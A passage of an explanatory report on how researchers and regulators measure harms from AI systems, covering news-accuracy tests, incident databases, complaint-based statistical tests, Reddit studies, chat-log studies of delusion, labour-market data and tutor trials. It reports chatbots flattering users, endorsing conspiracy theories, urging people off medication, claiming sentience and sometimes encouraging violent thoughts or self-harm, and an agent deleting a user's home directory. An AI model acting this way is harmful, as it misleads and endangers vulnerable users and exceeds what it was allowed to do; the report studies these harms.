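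Outside counts could become evidence in such a case. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026) reports that the Commission told Meta, in preliminary findings, that its risk assessment on children under 13 was "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because the company had not properly considered external evidence. The Commission has not said whether it will treat the counts of Grok's images the same way.

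Ireland's Data Protection Commission is instead investigating whether X had a lawful basis for processing the personal data of the people in the pictures and built in adequate protections. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* described that inquiry as open in May, and the regulator had apparently announced no decision by early December. The Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened its own investigation of X in September, but that one concerns age checks (*Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code*, 2026).

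In Britain, Ofcom began by running its own audit. In February it announced that its researchers would test X and Grok with accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. Unlike outside groups, it can also order X to hand over information. It found that some accounts without a verified age could reach pornography on X, and the company fixed this. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) notes that this fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation. On 14 October Ofcom set aside the child-protection duties, without reaching findings on them, to concentrate on illegal content. It promised another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

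Lawmakers acted faster than the investigators. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule before enforcing the one it had.

### False answers about the news

Most false answers do little damage to any one reader, and a reader who is misled may never find out. False answers are also harder to classify than other harmful outputs, because a rater has to know the right answer.

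The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the largest outside test in 2025 of how AI assistants answer questions about news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions about current events. Journalists rated about 2,700 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether they separated opinion from fact.

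At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers. Gemini had the highest rate, at 76%, followed by Copilot at 37%, ChatGPT at 36% and Perplexity at 30%. Serious sourcing faults, such as a missing or wrong attribution, affected 31% of the answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems. In one answer, given after Pope Francis had died, ChatGPT named him as the current pope. Gemini's high rate came mostly from sourcing, with serious faults in 72% of its answers, compared with under 25% for each of the others.

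News reports often shortened this to the claim that AI gets the news wrong 45% of the time. The 20% figure is closer to what most people would understand by "wrong". A reader who gets a correct answer with a broken link has not been misinformed, though the broadcaster that reported the story may have lost credit for it.

The study has other limits. The questions included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Most people don't phrase questions that way, and the instruction may have created extra chances for misattribution. The raters worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for readers. They also had to judge which problems were significant, and a Finnish journalist may have set a different threshold from a Georgian one.

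The test also used only 30 questions, and if the assistants tend to fail on the same ones, 90 answers to one question provide much less information than 90 answers to different questions. With an intraclass correlation of 5%, the 2,700 answers would provide about as much information as 500 independent ones. That is still more than enough to show that Gemini did worse than the others in this test, but the overall figure of 45% could change noticeably with another set of questions.

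The companies mostly did not dispute the ratings. OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were working to reduce false answers, Google had said it welcomed feedback, and Perplexity advertised an accuracy of 93.9% for one of its research modes. Perplexity's figure cannot be compared with the ratings because it comes from a different product and test.

The results are also out of date because the companies have since replaced the models. About six months earlier, the BBC had found significant problems in 51% of answers in a similar test of its own. In the BBC's part of the larger study the share was 37%, so the assistants were already improving.

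### Errors in search summaries

Many people who never open a chatbot read AI-written answers at the top of Google's search results. In April 2026 the *New York Times* published a test of these summaries, called AI Overviews, by the start-up Oumi. The test used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI had designed to be difficult for AI models. The summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had introduced a newer model. However, more than half of the correct answers in February cited pages that did not fully support them.

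An error rate of 9% is probably the best outside estimate from 2026, but it applies to SimpleQA's questions. Google objected that the set contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for, which is a reasonable objection to applying the 9% to all searches. Many searches produce no summary, many are for a particular website, and few are as obscure as a SimpleQA question. So 9% of the roughly five trillion searches Google handles a year, or 450 billion, is not a reliable estimate of the number of false answers. CCDH could extrapolate from its result because it had sampled at random from the images Grok posted, but nobody outside Google can draw a random sample of searches.

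The fall from 15% to 9% is more informative than either figure alone, because Oumi used the same questions both times. It suggests that the summaries became more accurate, at least on questions of this kind.

### From an error rate to a harm

Even a perfect error rate would measure only exposure. The total loss from false answers is approximately

loss = answers given × share false × share believed × share acted on × average loss

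Suppose an assistant answers 10 million questions about the news in a month, 20% of the answers are seriously wrong, and half the people who receive a wrong answer believe it. If one in a hundred of those believers then does something that costs £50, the total loss is £500,000. If only one in a thousand does, it is £50,000. A study like the EBU's narrows the uncertainty about the error rate, but there is much more uncertainty about how many people believe a wrong answer, how many act on it, and how much money they lose.

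The comparison also has to account for the sources people would have used instead. Someone who does not ask ChatGPT about a new tax may ask a friend or read the first website they find, and either may be wrong. If those sources mislead people 15% of the time and the assistant does so 20% of the time, only five of those 20 percentage points are attributable to the assistant. If the assistant is more accurate than those sources, it reduces the number of false beliefs even if it gives millions of false answers.

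An average error rate also counts every error equally, whether it is a wrong date for a film premiere or a wrong deadline for voter registration. The same error repeated to many people can do more damage than scattered errors, because it does not cancel out. If 100,000 people in one close constituency got the same wrong registration deadline, it could change the election result, and nobody would see this from a national error rate of 9%.

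## Reports from people who say an AI system harmed them

Another approach is to collect accounts from people who believed a chatbot's false answers. Some of them know what happened to them as a result, which a count of false answers does not show. A single account can reveal a kind of harm that nobody had thought to test for, and it may include what the person did next. Using a collection of complaints to estimate how many people a system has harmed is much harder.

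The number of complaints about an AI system doesn't show how many people it harmed unless we also know what share of those people complained. Suppose 500 people complain, correctly, that a chatbot's advice cost them money. If one in ten of the people it harmed complained, it harmed 5,000, but if one in a thousand did, it harmed 500,000. If complaints double in the month after a newspaper story, the harm may have doubled, or more people may have found out where to complain. Some complainants will also be wrong about the cause, since a person who loses money after following a chatbot's advice might have lost it anyway.

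### Databases built from news stories

Two public databases record incidents involving AI systems of every kind. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from the public. It covers events in which an AI system allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to find events in the international news. It classes an event as an incident if an AI system led to harm, and as a hazard if it could have. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives totals of more than 1,600 reports for the AI Incident Database and more than 17,000 incidents for the OECD's monitor.

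Software also writes the monitor's reasons for including an event. For example, the reason given for including Grok's sexualised images is that "the AI system's use directly led to harm". The OECD warns readers not to present such entries as its official view.

Most entries in both databases describe news events, as Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. One entry concerns police in New Orleans who used banned facial recognition software. It documents what the police did, not a particular failure of the software, so it does little to show how often the software misidentifies people.

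Harms that are small for each person, such as paying 20 cents too much for eggs, rarely become news. Instacart's price tests became newsworthy only after volunteers measured them, and even then a database of news events would naturally count the whole practice as one incident. Grok's three million images share a single entry, while a car crash that injures one person can have its own. The number of entries therefore mostly measures how much journalists write about AI.

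### A reporting system modelled on vaccine safety

Dai, Raji and colleagues propose a different kind of collection, which they call aggregated individual reporting. They first published the idea in 2025 and revised it in June 2026. Each collection would cover one AI system, and anyone the system affects could report a specific experience with it, including people who never chose to use it, such as a patient whose doctor relies on AI-written notes. An administrator would pool the reports over time, look for patterns, and act when a pattern met some condition. The proposal gives several examples:

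| System | Who collects the reports | Pattern that triggers action | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | US health agencies | A side effect appears more often than expected | Further research and public notice |
| A bank's loan software | A charity | One group's financially sound applicants are refused more often | Gathering evidence for a discrimination case |
| AI software that writes doctors' notes | A hospital | The software repeatedly makes one kind of error, such as with medicines taken on a schedule | Feedback to the developer and guidance for staff |
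| ChatGPT | OpenAI | A new model flatters users dangerously | A return to the previous model |

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), the only one of the four systems in full operation. It takes voluntary reports from patients and compulsory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. Because a single report of a sore arm or a heart problem can't show that a vaccine caused it, the agencies look for problems that are reported unusually often after a particular vaccine, then investigate whether the vaccine is responsible. Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

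Dai, Raji and colleagues contrast this with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau forwards each complaint to the bank, which has to respond. This may help the person who complained, but it does not address the cause of many similar complaints. Academics have found worrying patterns in the same data, so the complaints evidently contain more information than this procedure uses.

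Who collects the reports matters a great deal. A company knows when it changed its system, can look up further data and fix the fault, but it can also ignore the findings or keep them secret. A charity can publish them and go to the press or the courts, but it usually knows only what people choose to report, and it may run out of money. The browser extension UberCheats, which journalists had praised, no longer exists. Dai, Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that people may flood a collection with false reports, or never hear of it.

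They may be too optimistic about what such projects have achieved. For example, they credit FairFare, the Uber drivers' tool, with directly influencing legislation, which is more than its own researchers claim.

### Checking for a pattern after every report

An earlier paper sets out a statistical test for such a collection. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, ask whether some group of people suffers more than its share of the harm. For each group, the null hypothesis is

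μ < β × μ₀

where μ is the group's share of the reports, μ₀ is its share of everyone who used the system, and β is a number the administrator chooses. With β = 2, the test flags a group that makes up 10% of users only if there is strong evidence that it accounts for more than 20% of reports. The administrator has to know who uses the system, but not how many people it has harmed.

The administrator will want to check after every new report in order to catch a problem early. An ordinary test does not allow this, because someone who checks often enough will eventually get a "significant" result by chance. Dai, Gradu and colleagues solve the problem by treating the test as a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The administrator starts with an imaginary stake of $1 and updates it with each report:

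new stake = old stake × (1 + λ × (x − βμ₀))

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. If the null hypothesis is true, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $K is at most 1 in K. A large stake is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis, no matter how often the administrator has checked.

For a group that makes up 10% of users, with β = 2 and λ = 0.5, each report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.4, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If 20% of reports come from the group, the gains and losses balance on average. If 60% do, the stake typically passes $290 after about 36 reports, and the test flags the group. The threshold is $290 because there are 29 groups to watch and the chance of any false alarm is limited to 10%. In the version that Dai, Gradu and colleagues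 recommend, the size of the bet also adapts to earlier reports.

They tried the test on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Researchers already knew that the vaccines raise the risk in young men. When the reports were processed in the order they arrived, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 61 reports with β = 2 and after 80 with β = 3. Two other versions of the test needed between 34 and 111 reports. Depending on the version and β, the test would have flagged this group between 22 February and 20 April 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 to 612 reports, mostly in May, when the vaccine became available to more of them.

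A few dozen reports were enough because young men were so heavily over-represented. But the researchers tested only for myocarditis. In early 2021, doctors had to notice those cases and suspect the vaccine before anyone could have run that test. People who report problems with a chatbot may describe the same harm in many ways, and that harm may not have a name yet.

The test also cannot find a harm that everyone shares equally. If a shopping app overcharges all its customers by 20 cents, no group will stand out among the complaints, however many there are.

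### When some groups complain more than others

A group can account for too many reports because the system harms it more or because its members are readier to complain. The reports alone cannot show which. The test therefore needs an assumption about how much the willingness to report varies. If the group's number of reports per actual harm is at most b times the average, then

relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

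where the relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Suppose the test flags a group at β = 1.75, and no group over-reports by more than 25%, so b = 1.25. The group's risk is then at least 1.4 times the average. But if its members are 75% more likely than average to report a harm, b is 1.75 and the result is consistent with no extra risk at all. The opposite error is just as possible. A group that suffers twice the average harm but reports it half as often will look ordinary, and the test will miss it.

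Dai, Gradu and colleagues explored this with American mortgage data from 2019. They took about 183,000 applications refused by three large lenders and simulated complaints from the applicants. They counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant's debts were low relative to income. With β = 1.2, the betting test flagged a group after an average of 400 to 640 complaints, depending on who complained. With β = 1.8, it needed about 4,600 to 16,400, so guarding against unequal reporting can require many more complaints.

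In one simulation, applicants with poor finances were the most likely to complain. The quickest version of the test, with β = 1.6, then tended to flag groups whose risk was on average only 5% above normal. The betting test did much better here, flagging groups whose risk was on average 71% above normal. A careful test can therefore work even when complaints are skewed, but the researchers could check this only because they had the full data on refusals. An outside group collecting complaints about a chatbot could not make the same check.

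### The GPT-4o update

Complaints have sometimes brought quick results even without a formal system. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of its flattery. The model endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had withdrawn the update by 29 April, about a week later.

Dai, Raji and colleagues conclude that OpenAI noticed the problem because so many people posted about it. The timing supports this conclusion, although only OpenAI knows what its internal data showed. They suggest that likes and reposts on X partly served as a reporting system, by making it obvious that many people had encountered the same behaviour and objected to it.

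They also warn that complaints on social media reveal only problems that people enjoy sharing. The flattery affected almost everyone, and anyone could produce a funny or alarming screenshot of it in a minute. A fault that made answers slightly wrong for people with a rare disease would affect few users, and posts about it would be uninteresting.

At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed spiritual delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT. National publications covered the stories, but OpenAI did nothing as decisive as withdrawing the update. Dai, Raji and colleagues suspect that this was partly because Reddit threads and magazine features present individual stories, which a company can treat as exceptions. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, which seems at least as important. OpenAI could undo an update by restoring the old model,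 but some of the delusions had begun weeks before the update and could not be remedied so easily.

### What Reddit posts can reveal

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) later looked for this kind of problem systematically, in 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. Software sorted the posts into topics, and the researchers tracked how common each topic was each day. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, and about feeling attached to it, began to rise around the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. A running test like the one for vaccine reports would have raised an alert about the therapy posts on 29 October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged any such effect.

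The researchers had the benefit of hindsight because they chose to monitor therapy after it had become a public concern. The result also depended on how the software defined the topic. The test never raised an alert when topics were based on posts up to March 2023. With later topics, an alert about users' gratitude towards ChatGPT would have come at about the same time as the one about therapy, and people might not have thought it important.

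More posts about therapy don't mean more harm. A fifth of the posts about therapy alone also described how ChatGPT had helped, compared with 1.8% of all posts. People post about what seems new or upsetting to them, so the number of posts about a use doesn't reflect how common that use is. Posts about programming became less common over the three years, probably because using ChatGPT for it had become routine or programmers had moved to other forums.

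In the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30% of Reddit complaints about the change involved emotional support or attachment. An OpenAI study had estimated that about 2% of ChatGPT messages involved companionship or emotional issues. Dai, Garcia and colleagues see this gap as some evidence that the emotional effects were large. It could also mean that people are more likely to post about losing a companion than about losing a tool they used for spreadsheets. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, white and educated.

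Rowe and colleagues, most of them at Google, used one of the company's models to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and picked out 575,000 about harms from AI. They searched the 1,000 forums where such posts were most common, so the proportion is not an estimate of how often people are harmed. They counted fears about AI as well as actual injuries, and put 45% of the posts in a category for user frustration.

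The model's labelling errors also affect the total. Two researchers checked 50 posts that the model had labelled as describing an AI harm and found that only 35 did, which suggests that about 400,000 of the 575,000 posts were labelled correctly. Of 50 other posts that the model had rejected, one did describe an AI harm. Rowe and colleagues therefore report that the model found 97% of the relevant posts, but this applies only to a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts. In the full collection, rejected posts outnumber accepted ones by about nine to one. If one in 50 of the rejected posts was relevant, the model missed about 100,000 relevant posts and found only about 80%. One error is not enough for a firm estimate, but the true figure could easily be well below 97%.

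The study is more useful for finding kinds of harm than for counting them. Its categories include grief at losing an AI companion and unpredictable pay for gig workers, neither of which appeared in the expert list of AI risks the researchers used for comparison. In one post, a user reported that an AI agent had deleted their entire home directory while they were away from the computer. Posts about agents acting out of control rose steeply in early 2026, though so did the use of agents.

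### Accounts of delusion and crisis

Posts about delusions are usually short and often second-hand, but some people have kept their whole conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages provided by 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or by their families. The Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people emotionally harmed by AI, supplied some of the logs after removing identifying details. Journalists referred other participants after investigating their stories.

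With a psychiatrist's help, the researchers defined 28 behaviours and had an AI model look for them in every message. The model agreed with human reviewers nearly as well as the reviewers agreed with one another. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and showed signs of flattery or excessive agreement in more than 80%. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. When users mentioned suicide, the chatbots often acknowledged their feelings but occasionally encouraged self-harm. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

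These logs are strong evidence that chatbots have behaved dangerously towards people in distress. They do not show how often this happens, because the researchers recruited people who reported harm and excluded logs without signs of delusion. The logs also lack a comparison group, so it is unclear how much more flattery these people received than others. Conversations tended to continue for longer after either side expressed romantic interest or the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Such messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed in the conversation may have prompted the messages.

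Logs from more typical users could provide a comparison. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes 138,000 conversations from 300 people, who used their right under European data protection law to obtain their histories from OpenAI. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), the researchers used a survey platform to recruit people who said they were regular ChatGPT users, not people who said it had harmed them. Running Moore and colleagues' annotation tool on those conversations would show whether the same behaviours are common in ordinary use.

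Even then, people who agree to hand over their chats may differ from those who refuse. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) asked users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, to donate their chats. People who were single, had used chatbots for longer or disclosed more about themselves were more likely to agree, and people with higher well-being were less likely. Donated logs would therefore tend to overstate distress. As Meng's formula implies, recruiting more donors would not correct this bias unless they made up a large share of all users.

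Researchers can use medical records to find cases without relying on volunteers. Moore and colleagues mention a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. But such a review misses anyone who never saw a psychiatrist or whose psychiatrist did not ask about chatbots.

Researchers have also used donated logs to audit chatbots. *DelusionEval* (2026) took 677 conversation histories from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals and tested how current chatbots would respond. Another AI model checked the responses for 16 worrying behaviours. The chatbots still showed them, so the problem was not limited to older models. Because the test uses conversations that had already gone badly wrong, it is useful for comparing models but does not show how many users reach that point.

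OpenAI can search all its conversations for signs of crisis. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users, that came to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in the second.

These estimates have the denominator that the other sources lack, but they include people whose crisis ChatGPT did not cause. Some were already ill, and some may have turned to it because they had nobody else to talk to. ChatGPT caused no increase if 0.15% of the same people would have been planning suicide that week without it, but it added 80,000 people if the figure would have been 0.14%. It may also have talked some people out of suicide and made others worse, and OpenAI's total would not reveal either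 effect. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know what happens to similar people who do not use ChatGPT.

### Acting before the proof is complete

That kind of evidence takes years, and companies may replace the product before anyone has it. In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (2025), Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, and J. Nathan Matias, who studies technology at Cornell, argue that governments and scientists should not always wait. They describe a self-reinforcing cycle in which technology companies leave safety research to outsiders who have little money or data. The outsiders cannot produce good causal evidence in time, so governments find it hard to regulate, and the companies have even less reason to fund research.

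Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* opens with the case of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2017. A coroner's inquest attributed her death to depression and the negative effects of online content. According to the paper, technology companies took years to give the coroner's court data about her last months.

Orben and Matias want public registries where people can report harms from digital technology, as people already do for polluted waterways. The University of Cambridge quotes Matias as saying that people gain nothing from being told to distrust their experience "when that evidence is not being compiled". Orben and Matias also propose "minimum viable evidence", a lower standard of proof for starting to test a remedy. Panels of scientists, affected people or other members of the public could set the standard, and it would fall further if a company obstructed research.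 Testing a remedy can also provide evidence of the cause. For example, if a warning or a limit on session length reduces crises in a trial, the feature it changed was probably contributing to them.

Public reports would also contribute to a "bad if true" list of possible harms, ranked by how serious each would be if real. Orben and Matias take the idea from chemical safety, where independent bodies publish lists of potentially harmful substances and manufacturers use them to look for safer alternatives. Scientists could use the list to decide what to study, and companies would learn early what they might have to fix.

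One objection is that such a list would raise false alarms, because it would name products before anyone had shown that they caused harm. A company could lose customers over a coincidence. Consumer Reports, which supports the idea, says that critics already accuse it of overreacting when it moves quickly. The reply is that the list would alert people to possible harms without claiming to confirm them, and that entries would move up, down or off as evidence came in. Pooling evidence could also discourage people from drawing conclusions from a single study.

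This reply depends on people reading the list as intended, which is doubtful. At least one later account dropped the caveats from CCDH's estimate of images of children, and a newspaper could also drop the "if true". Still, a false alarm does little damage if it only leads a regulator to ask a company for data or a university to run a trial. Removing a product is riskier, because some people may depend on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, users wrote 552 posts on r/ChatGPT in about a week, or 11% of the total, complaining about losing the old model or their control over the service. Withdrawing a chatbot should therefore require much stronger evidence than putting it on the list.

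## Population statistics and field trials

Some harms go unreported because the people affected cannot tell that AI harmed them. A graduate who applies for a junior job and hears nothing cannot tell whether the employer gave the work to software, and the employer may never have advertised other jobs that it would once have filled. Testing a chatbot would not reveal a drop in hiring either, because its answers do not depend on how many people companies hire. Researchers have to look for such effects in payroll records, surveys and other data on large numbers of people.

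Nearly every employer can use AI, so there is no untouched group of workers to compare with the rest. Economists instead compare occupations in which AI could do much of the work with those in which it could do little. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes several prominent studies that do this by combining employment data with a score for each occupation. Economists call the score "exposure", although it usually measures what AI could do in a job, not whether anyone in that job uses it.

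### Scoring an occupation

One widely used score comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2024). They had OpenAI's model GPT-4 rate the tasks in O*NET, a US government database that lists what people in each occupation do. A task counts in full if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. It counts half if that would require extra software built on the model, and otherwise it counts as zero:

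β = share of tasks exposed directly + 0.5 × share exposed with extra software

If a bookkeeper has ten equally important tasks, of which four are directly exposed and four need extra software, β is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Researchers rank occupations by β and usually divide them into five groups.

This score is one AI model's prediction of what such models can do. The Anthropic Economic Index instead tracks actual use, based on the questions people ask Anthropic's chatbot Claude. It records which occupations' tasks they ask about and whether they hand the task over or work on it with Claude's help. However, the index covers only one company's products, and outsiders depend on Anthropic to publish it.

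### Young workers in three countries

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used American records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample follows between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. From November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. Their main result compares the two:

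1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 19%

Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the others. Departures from exposed jobs did not rise, so the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from more job losses. Total employment in this age group fell by only about 2%, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists at Google, think the AI explanation is flawed. One rival explanation is that interest rates started rising in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and the gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI stayed at about 18 percentage points. The test is imperfect because their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries,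 while many jobs exposed to AI are in offices.

Education is a more serious difficulty. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to 9 points. In a second sample it fell from 19 points to 6, which could be due to chance. If graduates were struggling for unrelated reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimates are better. But AI may be especially good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the real effect. It is impossible to tell from the data which explanation is right, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have estimated a causal effect.

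Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen further than a return to normal after a pandemic boom would explain. Relative to employment in the least exposed occupations, it rose by about 13 points by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30, leaving it about 17 points below its level before the pandemic.

In October 2026 the French central bank published *Generative AI*, in which Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the reduction at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

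Fewer contracts do not necessarily mean fewer jobs, because fewer people were leaving theirs. If 20 people leave a firm of 100 each year, it has to hire 20 to stay the same size. If only 15 leave, it can hire a quarter fewer people without shrinking. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that reported intensive use of AI and other firms. Young people looking for a first job may still suffer when existing staff stay, but in that case AI is not necessarily the cause.

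Remote work is another possible explanation. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) notes that the jobs people can do from home tend to be the easiest to automate. Employers may also be reluctant to hire beginners they cannot train in person. In the American payroll data, adjusting for remote work reduced the gap only from 18 points to 15. However, Lambert and Schindler, using online job advertisements and professional profiles, found that remote work accounted for much more of the pattern.

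Statistics Canada examined labour force surveys from 2006 to August 2026 and found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) gives the hiring rates for workers aged 15 to 29. In jobs with low exposure to AI, the rate fell from 4% in the six months before November 2022 to 3.3% in the six months before August 2026. In jobs where AI seemed more likely to replace people, it fell from 3.2% to 3%. If AI were the main cause of the decline, one would expect hiring to have fallen more in the second group.

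Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, pointed to American tariffs, changes in immigration and rapid population growth. Hiring in coding-heavy jobs did fall, from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had exceeded 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have been correcting for overhiring during the pandemic.

| | United States | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Payroll records | Hires and departures by occupation | Labour force surveys |
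| Ages | 22 to 25 | 21 to 29 | 15 to 29 |
| Compared with | Young workers in less exposed jobs | Young workers in less exposed jobs | Young workers in less exposed jobs |
| Result | Employment 19% below the level needed to keep pace | Permanent hiring fell more in exposed jobs | Hiring fell more in less exposed jobs |
| Main rival explanation | Unrelated setbacks for graduates | Remote work and fewer departures | Tariffs, immigration and pandemic over-hiring |

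### How all three could be right

The American result is about how many young people have jobs, while the other two studies are mainly about hiring. The studies also cover different age ranges, which matters because the effect seems to be strongest among the youngest workers. In the American data, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 18 points for people aged 22 to 25. It was only 5 points for those aged 26 to 30, and that smaller gap could be due to chance. A study that combines all workers under 30 could easily miss the effect.

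Each result also depends on what happened in the comparison group. If employment in less exposed American jobs had stayed level instead of growing by 10%, the same 11% fall would have produced a gap of 11%. If tariffs and immigration policy mainly hurt young Canadians in shops and warehouses, the comparison would hide some or all of the damage AI did to office jobs.

Even two sources from the same country can differ. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the payroll data with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap was 13 points in the payroll data but 2 points in the survey. The survey estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from a gap of 5.5 points to a small difference in the other direction, so sampling error in the survey is unlikely to explain the discrepancy. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and workers in exposed occupations,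 and it includes only firms that stayed with ADP throughout. The 19% may therefore be accurate for those firms but too high for the United States.

The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had increasing difficulty finding work in highly exposed occupations after 2019, compared with less exposed ones. It counted how many job-seekers found work, whereas Statistics Canada's hiring rate covers people who already have jobs. An earlier Statistics Canada study found that the number of coding professionals under 30 had stagnated while the number aged 30 to 49 grew, so a result for all exposed jobs may hide problems in one of them.

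A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, cites other American and British studies that found reduced hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that it was too early to determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because few firms had adopted it. These assessments are compatible, because there is fairly good evidence that young people in some countries find it harder to enter exposed occupations, but much weaker evidence of how far AI is responsible.

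### Trials of AI tutors

Schools and universities can randomly choose which classes get an AI tutor, an option economists lack when they study AI's effects on occupations. Random assignment keeps unusually keen or struggling students from distorting the comparison by choosing the tutor themselves. A university can run such a trial without any records from the company that made the tutor.

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) compared sections of the same course across 30 instructors at an American university. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. The student would probably not suspect the tutor, since disappointing grades have many causes.

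Detecting an effect this large would take about 115 students per group if their outcomes were independent. A trial that assigns whole sections needs more students, because those in the same section share a teacher and often a marking standard.

Google DeepMind's trial, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026), had the opposite result. Eight weeks of lessons in which teachers used Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils there typically gain in a year. Stronger pupils gained most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between them and weaker pupils.

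Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026) reports a trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools in which the Khan Academy learning site produced similarly small gains with and without an AI tutor. Pupils seldom used the tutor, so the trial is weak evidence about the effects of regular use. If a tutor raised its users' scores by 0.2 standard deviations but only one pupil in ten used it, the average gain across all pupils would be 0.02, and detecting that would take about 39,000 pupils per group even if their scores were independent.

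The trials differ in too many ways to show why one tutor helped and another did harm. Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, which may have stopped pupils from simply asking for answers, but the students' ages, the courses and the tests also differed. No single trial can show whether AI tutors in general are good or bad for learning.

A campaign that looks for harm has to be prepared for a result like Sierra Leone's. If it publishes only the trials that show harm, its critics will be right to distrust all of them. It can avoid this by announcing beforehand which outcome it will measure and promising to publish whatever it finds. The same precaution is equally useful when Google tests its own product, because Google has the opposite incentive.

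### Crash rates for driverless cars

Driverless cars are another case in which people looking for harm may find a benefit. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes on public roads that cause injury or property damage. The rule applies if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company cannot avoid reporting by switching the system off just before impact. If companies obey the rule, these reports should include nearly every serious case, unlike voluntary complaints.

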